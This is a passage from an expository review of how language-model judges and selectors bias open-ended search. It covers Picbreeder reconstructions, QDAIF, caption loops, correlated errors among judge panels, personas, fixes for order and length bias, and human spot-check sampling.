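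Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, ten times the length of OMNI-EPIC's 200-iteration run, and the researchers ran every setting six times. They estimate that a run as large as their human archive of almost 10,000 pictures would cost about $10,000 if the model had access to its whole session, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

Earle and colleagues wanted to give the model as little guidance as possible, but their prompt tells it to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects", to work in greyscale about 78% of the time, and to aim for colour in 64% of the final archive. The original visitors had no such goal. The researchers also had to fix the length of a session, because when the model could publish at any time, it did so quickly and often, and treated every small variation on a picture as worth sharing.

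### Recognisable pictures, little variety

The researchers compared the archives on four measures:

- Recognisable objects: how well the best-matching picture in the archive fits each of 1,824 names of common things, according to a model that compares text with images. The paper defines this as a distance but treats higher scores as better, so it is presumably a similarity.
- Visual variety: the program picks 100 pictures that are as different from one another as possible, then finds how far the worst-represented picture is from the nearest of them. A larger distance means more variety.
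- Caption variety: the same calculation, applied to one-sentence captions by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Tree balance: how evenly descendants are spread over the archive's family tree. A low score means that a few pictures have most of the descendants.

The table gives averages over the six runs, except for the human archive, since there is only one. In the standard setting, the model keeps one previous step in memory.

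| Who chose the pictures | Recognisable objects | Visual variety | Caption variety | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Gemini, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Gemini, 25% of breeding steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Gemini, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Gemini, full memory and a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
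| Gemini, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

In the standard setting, Gemini was asked for recognisable objects, and it closed most of the gap between chance and people on that measure but almost none of the gap in variety. Its archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same picture, and shapes like foxes and fishbones recurred especially often.

People and the model could also reach similar pictures by different paths. Both archives contain a similar-looking car. The human car's published ancestors include a face, an eye and a frog, while the model's car descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues suggest that people take larger steps in meaning, although they illustrate this with only one pair of lineages.

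The low tree balance shows that the model kept returning to a few favourites. People's tree is also less balanced than one produced by chance, so they did this too, but less than the model. The model seems to have amplified a human habit, though the comparison is imperfect because people and the model worked under different conditions.

### Noise, memory and personalities

Replacing a quarter of the model's breeding choices with random ones increased variety without making the pictures in the archive less recognisable. A larger share of random choices did make them less recognisable.

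Memory had a less regular effect. Without it, the model published so many duplicates that its archives were less varied than those produced by chance. A memory of one step largely fixed this, but with ten steps the archives became less varied again, and several runs filled up with almost photographic views of soda cans from above. The researchers suspect that a model sticks more closely to its earlier reasons when it can read them. Variety recovered when the model could see its whole session, but the prompt in that setting also warned against redundant pictures, so the longer memory may not have caused the recovery.

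Personalities increased variety the most. A language model wrote 1,000 short traits, such as a preference for pictures that look like whirlpools, and each session received one at random. The resulting archives matched the human one in caption variety and came close in visual variety. However, 10% to 20% of the pictures were dense, meaningless patterns that rarely appeared in other settings. Gemini may have given these patterns very different captions, which would raise the caption variety score without adding pictures that a person would find different. No human raters examined the archives.

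### Can the experiment isolate the selector?

In OMNI-EPIC, a biased generator and a biased judge can produce the same archive. In the runs described here, the generator is random mutation, which works the same way whoever is choosing. The runs with random selection show what mutation produces by itself. Anything beyond that must come from the choices, or from the instructions and display that influenced them.

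Three further results point to the model's own preferences. In one setting, every breeding step was random, and the model only rated pictures and chose which published ones to branch. Tree balance was still only 0.275, about half the value for pure chance, so the model's favouritism must act mainly through its choice of starting pictures. The display probably strengthens this favouritism, because it shows a picture more often once that picture gets an early lead in branches or ratings. The system therefore lacks the random choice of parents that kept drift slow in the growing archive.

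Changing the model also changed the motifs, even though every model had the same mutations to work with. Gemini 3 Pro, although newer, produced archives of less recognisable images than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept selecting mushroom shapes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended towards psychedelic patterns, though it also produced a crude skull, and two Qwen models produced almost nothing but visual noise.

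The most direct evidence comes from a preference that the researchers wrote into the prompt, so nobody had to infer it from the archive. In a run with ten personalities, one searched for the dry red of terracotta clay, and a whole region of the archive filled with nearly identical swatches of that colour.

These results show that a selector's preferences can shape an archive over 2,000 sessions, but not where Gemini's unprompted preferences come from or whether people share them. The instruction to evolve familiar objects could explain part of the repetition, since a picture that already looks like a fox is a safe starting point for evolving a fox. Visual errors could explain another part, because the models sometimes confused the positions of pictures or misdescribed them. The experiment also didn't test whether the model favours an irrelevant feature such as strong contrast. Every breeding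 step is a choice among 15 visible pictures, so researchers could use the logs to compare the chosen pictures with the rejected ones, then give people the same sets and instructions.

### Stories and opinions scored by a model

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system that evolved texts, some of which people then read. Its archive was divided into cells, for example along a scale from romance to horror. One language model wrote a new text modelled on examples from the archive. Another placed the text in a cell and gave it a quality score between 0 and 1, based on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the text was good or on topic. The new text entered the archive only if its cell was empty or if it outscored the text already there, which it then replaced. Because the archive keeps only the highest scorer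 in each cell, the system is exposed to the winner's curse.

The runs lasted 2,000 rounds and produced opinions about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician. Six readers rated 140 of the texts from 1 to 5, with two readers for each text. The readers were the researchers and some colleagues, but they did not know which method had produced each text.

Human ratings generally rose with the model's score, but among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1, the two were unrelated. Bradley and colleagues suspect that these texts had features that the model scores highly but people don't value. A less worrying explanation is that scores so close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish one text from another. The two readers of a text also differed by 0.9 points on average, so small differences in quality would be hard to detect. Either way, the score is least informative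 where the system relies on it most, because a cell that has been contested many times will usually hold a text with a score near 1.

Some of the texts suggest that the judge overlooked obvious faults. When the researchers started a run without handwritten examples, the opinions it produced kept repeating phrases such as "Here is a random opinion piece", apparently left over from the prompt. These opinions had survived 2,000 rounds of selection, but readers gave them an average rating of 1.7. The judge didn't have to favor such a phrase for it to persist, as long as it didn't reject the phrase and the generator kept copying it.

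The search also showed less benefit in the readers' scores than in the model's. The system was significantly better than every simpler method at finding good texts across all the cells when the model scored them. But the readers' scores put it level with a method that did no searching and generated every text from the same handwritten examples (0.772 against 0.767 on a combined measure of quality and variety). That method sometimes copied whole passages from the examples, which may have raised its score. Each figure is also based on only 15 texts.

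Another version ignored variety and kept only the 100 highest-scoring texts. Its early texts were diverse, but later ones scored higher and were similar in phrasing and style. Readers rated its texts 3.5 on average, compared with 3.9 for the version with cells and 3.3 for a version that kept everything. Selecting for the model's score alone may therefore have improved quality slightly, but it also reduced variety.

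When the researchers replaced the model's verdict with an embedding model's measure of similarity to a short description, a different fault appeared. The top-scoring texts came to resemble the description itself, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and readers liked them less.

In a separate experiment, GPT-4 both wrote and rated poems, and the researchers noticed that the higher-rated poems tended to be longer. This is only weak evidence of verbosity bias, because the higher-rated poems also fitted their genres better and nobody measured whether the archive's poems grew longer as the run continued.

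### Loops without a judge

Repetition can also build up when nothing is selected. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a text and another describe the picture in at most 50 words. The description became the text for the next picture. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 deliberately varied starting texts at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs.

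The runs ended in a small set of stock scenes, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, then to a luxurious room with no people, and ended with a room decorated in red. Raising the temperature made successive descriptions vary more but didn't stop the runs from converging.

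Hintze and colleagues count 12 motifs, but the number depends on the method. The same analysis found more groups within most single temperatures than in all 700 runs together, so it can't have been counting distinct scenes. The instruction to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have favoured storms and cathedrals. In a follow-up with four image generators and four describing models, the choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed at each step, and the choice of image generator for 0.2%. The narrowing may therefore depend more on what the descriptions leave out than on what the image generator can draw.

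Such loops also settle quickly. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), the similarity between successive pictures in a comparable loop was generally above 0.75 from the second round onward.

No step in Hintze and colleagues' loop judges the pictures, although they write of systems that judge their own output. Every picture has exactly one successor, so the selection term in Price's equation is zero and all the change comes from transmission. The loop is almost the reverse of the Picbreeder experiment, in which mutation is blind and the model only selects.

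### Retelling a text fifty times

Researchers can track particular features of a text through a chain of retellings. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) asked a model to rephrase a text written by a person, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They then passed the output to a fresh copy of the model and repeated this for 50 steps. They tested six models and 20 starting texts.

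Toxic language fell almost to zero within a few steps. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. A generator like GPT-4o-mini could therefore lengthen an archive's task descriptions even if the judge had no bias toward longer text.

To measure the pull on a feature, Perez and colleagues fitted a line to the starting and final values:

final value = I + s × starting value.

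Suppose a chain turns a feature's starting value x into I + sx. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the value towards a fixed point, I / (1 − s), which the study calls an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 800 characters and s is 0.2, a text of 500 characters would end the first chain at 900 and one of 3,000 at 1,400. Further chains would bring both closer to 1,000. The study found an attractor for every combination of model, task and feature.

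The pull was weakest when the model rephrased the text and strongest when it continued it. This is partly expected, because a continuation doesn't have to repeat anything from the original. The result still matters for open-ended search, because a prompt for something new and interesting leaves the generator at least as free as a prompt to take inspiration from a text.

A short test can also rank models wrongly. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

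The evidence from chains on negativity is mixed. Perez and colleagues cite Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), who found that a model retelling stories tends to preserve negative information over positive, as people do. In the chains Perez and colleagues ran, the two freer tasks moved texts towards a more positive tone than rephrasing did. A generator could therefore spread negativity or remove it, depending on the prompt.

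### Following an error from one generation to the next

None of these experiments tracked a feature such as negativity, length or vividness through a run in which a model judge did the selecting. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found none that did, though some may exist. The related *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses model judges to drive an evolutionary search, names their preferences for length and position as known weaknesses, and tries to steady their judgments by splitting a vague goal into specific requirements. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) points out that the best-known studies of judge bias used fixed pairs of answers, so they can't show what happens when a judge's verdicts affect what it sees next.

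The closest measurement comes from runs in which test scores, rather than a model's judgment, determined the selection. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions into types. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the program adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored versions on 600 other questions that never influenced the selection. The selection error is the gap between the two scores.

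The gap grew over the first few generations. After 11 to 20 generations, it had risen by 13.6 percentage points when the selection set had 16 questions, 7.2 when it had 64, and 1.7 when it had 256. Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse, so a lenient rule had many chances to adopt a harmful change that happened to score well.

However, the error didn't keep growing at the same rate. Once a version has won partly by luck, later versions have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and suggest that it blocks some harmful changes, and perhaps some good ones too. Similarly, an overrated story in Bradley and colleagues' text archive could keep its cell against better ones.

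Test questions have right answers, and the error here is mostly random. A judge's attention bias would skew its choices in the same direction every time. The design would still work for interestingness if people rated a sample of accepted and rejected items from every generation and the system never used their ratings to select.

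## Trials of remedies: panels, personas and human spot checks

Human ratings are the most direct check on a model judge, but they are slow and expensive, so developers usually try cheaper fixes first, such as adding more judges or changing the prompt. These fixes work best on errors that differ between judges and do much less to correct a bias that every judge shares. Judges that learned a bias from human writing probably share it.

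### What a panel can average away

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They had three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) mark answers to factual questions independently, then combined the verdicts. The panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on all three sets of questions, at less than a seventh of the cost. But part of GPT-4's weakness came from its prompt. On one set, telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with people from 0.63 to 0.73, compared with 0.76 for the panel, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

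A panel dilutes a bias that only one member has. If one of three judges adds 0.9 points to work from its own model family, the average rises by only 0.3. For random errors, the benefit depends on how often the judges make the same ones. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, then averaging k of them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation can raise this above 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

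Averaging more judges doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If each judge overrates colourful tasks by half a point and also makes its own random errors, averaging a thousand judges removes nearly all the random error but leaves the half point. If the judges overrated every task by half a point, the bias wouldn't show up in the correlation between their errors, because constant shifts don't affect correlation.

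### How many independent judges a panel contains

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some questions may have one tempting wrong answer, which would attract people too.

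Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges also give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A judge from a different company than the generator, as in OMNI-EPIC, may therefore still share many of the generator's blind spots.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation, the majority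 vote of equally accurate but independent judges was right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. But developers need human labels to find out which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice when they have none.

Stronger judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs with known labels.

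| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel has the highest effective number of independent judges but is slightly less accurate than the three leading models. On a second dataset, about safety, it was the most accurate panel, scoring 71.3% against their 68.0%. A high effective number therefore helps only if the added judges are reasonably accurate.

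Faulty labels may account for part of the leading models' high correlation. Suppose two judges each misjudge 5% of pairs, independently, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be right about a mislabelled pair and so both be marked wrong, which alone produces an error correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that extra label errors barely changed the correlation, but they tested this with the small models, whose own errors far outnumber the faulty labels. This problem is worse for interestingness, because there is no answer key.

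Adding many more models to a panel brings little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two independent votes on the kinds of task that Kohli used. Changing the members worked better. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panel's errors became more varied, and its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strong models they removed had mostly duplicated the others. Finding such swaps requires human labels as well as the models' verdicts.

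### A pool that resembles human raters

None of these tasks involves interestingness. Mishra and colleagues ran a more relevant test, pooling the ratings that 12 models gave to their 18 maths problems. They tried every combination of models and used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each pool's ratings were from people's. The best pool, which contained three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3, was 9.07 points away. The best single model was 12.4 points away, and the ratings from two halves of the human participants were 9.5 points apart.

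Adding more models tended to make the match worse. On its own, o3 was the worst match of the 12 models, yet it was in each of the three best pools, presumably because its ratings covered part of the human range that the Mistral models missed. Twelve models can form 4,083 pools, so the best one could have matched well by chance. But when Mishra and colleagues chose pools using some of the problems and tested them on the rest, the distance was still only 9.13. However, people had written or adapted all of these problems, and the same models were much worse at predicting ratings of machine-written ones.

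An open-ended system can easily lose this improvement by averaging the pool's ratings, which removes the variety that made the pool resemble people. The system could keep that variety by picking one model at random to judge each item, so that items that only some models like would sometimes survive. However, this would make individual verdicts less reliable, and any preference shared by the whole pool would remain.

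### Personas

Developers can also try to get varied opinions from one model by assigning it different personas. Demographic labels did not change GPT-4o's judgments of photographs, but random personalities made the Picbreeder archives much more varied. Those personalities included a specific taste, which the model has to guess when it is given only a demographic label.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested such guesses with 23 open models. The models rated how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were, with and without a persona, a description of the person they should answer for. The study compared their ratings with those of real people who fitted the description. Personas brought 10 of 11 raw pretrained models closer to the human ratings. Among 12 models trained to follow instructions, personas helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

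Personas changed the instruction-trained models' ratings in ways that had little to do with real differences between groups. On a scale of offensiveness from 0 to 1, women's ratings were only 0.003 above the overall average, but telling these models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above average, and the matching persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Asian annotators gave below-average politeness ratings, but the matching persona raised the models' ratings. Personas still often brought the models' politeness ratings closer to the annotators', mainly because the models had started too low and almost any persona raised their ratings.

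In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues had models grade a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had already graded each student, and their totals differed by an average of 2.6 points out of 35. The researchers told the models to act as a harsh teaching assistant who awards the minimum defensible score and never gives partial credit for a task that doesn't run. With this persona, 14 of 17 open models had average errors of at least 8 points, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. Leading closed models became harsher but remained usable. GPT-5.5's average error, for example, rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points.

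The harsh persona's rules about withholding credit did more damage than its tone. Personas described as "rigorous" or "exacting", without those rules, each pushed only two of 13 models past the same limit. On a second exam, taken by 1,038 students, the harsh persona made ten models worse and seven better. Most models had been too generous on that exam, so the harshness partly cancelled their error. A "demanding critic" persona might improve a lenient judge of interestingness in the same way, without making it better at telling good ideas from dull ones. Raising the acceptance threshold would correct the leniency more predictably.

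Habibullah and colleagues largely removed the problem by fine-tuning five small models on about 3,900 graded answers. Harsh personas then changed the average error by at most 0.32 points. This result is encouraging for OMNI's proposal to fine-tune judges on human feedback, although grades depend on a written marking scheme, which interestingness doesn't have.

Other tests give little reason to expect personas to make a judge more human. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) found that personas did not consistently improve agreement with people about which search results were relevant. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), models that played experts did worse on multiple-choice questions, though this didn't test their judgment of other people's work. In one version of the games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*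 (2026), players should avoid giving the same answer, and models with personas based on 50 real participants still did much worse at this than people. Personas that state a specific taste may help widen a search, but developers shouldn't treat the resulting opinions as a sample of human ones.

### Order, rubrics and length

Soumik compared several cheaper fixes on five judges from 2024 and 2025:

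- Order swap: the judge compares each pair in both orders, and the system declares a tie if the verdicts differ.
- Rubric: the judge scores five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, as well as giving a verdict.
- Step-by-step reasoning: the judge analyses both answers before giving a verdict.
- Combined: all three.

The table shows the change in agreement with the reference verdicts, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary answers that people had compared, and the second is for misleading pairs, in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

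| Judge | Order swap | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 / −7.5 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 / −11.1 | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 / −6.5 | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |

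Step-by-step reasoning is the safest choice, since it never lowered agreement. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The clearest gains on the ordinary pairs came from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method.

Order swapping did badly on the misleading pairs because one answer was always better, so every tie counted as an error. On the ordinary pairs, the reference verdict was a tie 24% of the time, while four of the five judges originally declared ties only 3% or 4% of the time. A method that produces more ties therefore gains some agreement automatically. In an open-ended search, the program could settle these ties at random, which would remove the effect of position but also discard some correct verdicts.

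Better agreement with people doesn't mean less bias. With the combined method, four of the five judges favoured padded answers more than before. GPT-4o's verbosity score, for example, rose from −0.04 to +0.28, where zero means no preference. No method reduced this bias in all the judges. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it remained large. Soumik recommends the simpler remedy of putting all answers in the same format before judging them.

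Length is harder to standardise. Soumik cites length-controlled win rates (Dubois and colleagues, 2024), which estimate how often one system would beat another if their answers were equally long, but did not test them. Such a correction can go too far, because some tasks need a long description. A developer could instead ask the generator to describe every task within the same word limit, although this might remove details that matter.

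### Correcting an average with a random sample

Prompt changes leave developers unsure how much bias remains. They can estimate the judge's average error by asking people to rate a random sample of the items:

corrected average = judge's average over all items + average of (human rating − judge's rating) in the sample.

For example, suppose a judge gives 10,000 tasks an average of 7.0 out of 10. People rate a random sample of 250 of these tasks and score them 0.8 points lower than the judge on average. The corrected average for all 10,000 is 6.2. This works even if the judge is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias.

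Adding the judge's ratings can also make the estimate more precise than using the human ratings alone. If human and model ratings are equally spread out and correlate at r, the variance of the estimate is about 2(1 − r) times the variance with human ratings alone. At r = 0.75, half as many human ratings give the same precision, but at r = 0.5 this simple version saves nothing. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no correction method can save more than half the human labels when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This limit applies to a search that uses one model as both generator and judge.

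The tasks that people rate have to be a random sample. If people rate only the tasks that look interesting, the correction will be wrong for the rest. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a more elaborate correction for when the human ratings don't represent the target population. It combines those ratings with ratings from a model that uses personas, and the personas only have to provide useful predictions because the human ratings correct their errors.

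For yes-or-no verdicts, a developer might want to know how often the judge and a person disagree. If the true rate is about 20%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 checks.

Halving the margin would take about four times as many checks. For an archive of 1,000 items, about 198 checks would be enough for the original margin, because they would cover a substantial share of the archive. Two people should rate some of the same items, since a 20% disagreement rate between the model and a person is unremarkable if people disagree with each other just as often.

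A sample of 246 is too small to detect the kind of bias that causes slow drift. In the calculations on repeated selection, the judge accepted 88% of showy items and 84% of plain ones. To find out whether people share this preference, developers would have to measure the gap between human acceptance rates for the two kinds to within about four percentage points, which takes roughly 580 ratings of each. Matched pairs that differ only in the showy feature should need fewer ratings, because the other differences between items would cancel out.

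Correcting the average also leaves the archive unchanged. The corrected average may show that the tasks are duller than the judge's scores suggest, but the same tasks still serve as parents for new ones. To change which tasks survive, developers would have to retrain the judge, hide the feature that biases its scores, or adjust the scores of tasks with that feature.

### Which items people should check

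A random sample provides little information about the items that the judge scores highest. In an archive of 10,000 items, a sample of 246 would include only two or three from the top 1%. If a system selects the highest-scoring items, its developers therefore need to draw a second sample from the top and analyse it separately.

A model judge's top scores can be misleading. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), by Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, used a model judge called UMBRELA to reorder the results of competing search systems, then scored the systems with the same judge. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but they scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when people judged the results. The reordering did improve results by human standards, so the judge was useful for selection even though its scores became far too high. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the model's scores also did not predict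 human ratings among the highest-scoring texts.

People should also check some rejected items. Checking only accepted items can reveal that a judge is too lenient, but not that it keeps discarding a kind of idea that people would find interesting.

Human checkers may defer to the model, which Dietz and colleagues call the rubber-stamp effect. Hiding the model's verdict and mixing accepted items with rejected ones should prevent most of it. Even a plain author label shifted people's choices in the experiment with *Exercises in Style*. Developers who want to show the verdict, perhaps to save time, could show it to a random half of the raters and measure how the two groups' ratings differ.

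Careful sampling can't remove a bias that the raters share, such as lay readers' taste for irrelevant neuroscience. Experts are a better check on that bias. To counter a bias toward vivid or negative items, developers could show raters a plain version of each item, or ask what someone could learn from it instead of how interesting it is. Nobody has tested whether these changes give better ratings for open-ended search.

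### Asking people what is similar

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) uses human judgments of similarity to decide what counts as variety. A person sees three items and says which of two is more like the third. The system learns from many such answers to place similar items close together on a map, then searches for a good item in each region.

In simulated robotics tasks, the method worked about as well as hand-designed measures of variety, although a program that already knew the right measure gave the answers in place of people. With real human judgments of image similarity, the method made a text-to-image model's pictures more varied, and people in a user study preferred the results.

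Raters who compare items for similarity don't have to say which is better, so a taste for dramatic pictures has less influence on their answers. That taste could still affect the map if people judge similarity mainly by how dramatic the pictures are. The method also needs a separate measure of quality, and if a model supplies it, the model's biases can still determine which item wins within each region.

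### Evidence from outside the judge

Some checks don't require anyone's opinion of an item. Gangloff's formula for theorems and a model judge worked better together than either did alone, and a search of earlier papers can find some old ideas that have been reworded. OMNI measures the robot's learning progress, which doesn't improve just because a task description appeals to the judge. Each of these signals has its own weaknesses, so the benefit comes from combining it with a judge that makes different errors.

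Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise*, replaced the question "is this interesting?" with a measure of how much an experiment changes a model's mind. The system proposes a hypothesis about a dataset and repeatedly asks a language model whether it is true. It then tests the hypothesis on the data and asks again. Surprise is the distance between the two sets of beliefs:

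surprise = D_KL(belief after the experiment ‖ belief before it),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if nothing has changed. In a simplified version with a single probability, a fall from 90% confidence to 20% scores 1.36, while a rise from 60% to 70% scores 0.02. The search then explores further around hypotheses that produced large changes.

On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, this system made 5% to 29% more discoveries that surprised the model than competing methods did with the same budget. Experts found about two-thirds of its discoveries surprising. Unlike a judge that rates a proposal by its wording, the system has to run the experiment before it can give a high score. But it still measures surprise against the model's beliefs, so a result can be surprising merely because the model lacked relevant knowledge, and a surprising result isn't necessarily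 useful. A programming error can also produce a very surprising result, so a search that rewards surprise may collect faulty experiments unless something else checks them.

An item's usefulness often becomes clear only after the system has had time to build on it. Developers could measure whether practising one task helps a robot learn others. For a mathematical definition, they could count the later results that use it, as Gangloff did. The drawback is that a valuable item may look useless for many rounds, as the ancestors of Picbreeder's skull presumably did.

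Counting descendants can also repeat the judge's bias. An item that the judge likes gets more chances to become a parent, so it will usually have more descendants even if it is no better than the rest. To avoid this, a system could give extra offspring to randomly chosen items, including a few that the judge rejected, and compare their descendants. The comparison would have to use learning, experimental results or human ratings, because scoring the descendants with the same judge would reintroduce its bias. The Picbreeder reconstruction suggests that a moderate amount of random selection need not hurt the results much.
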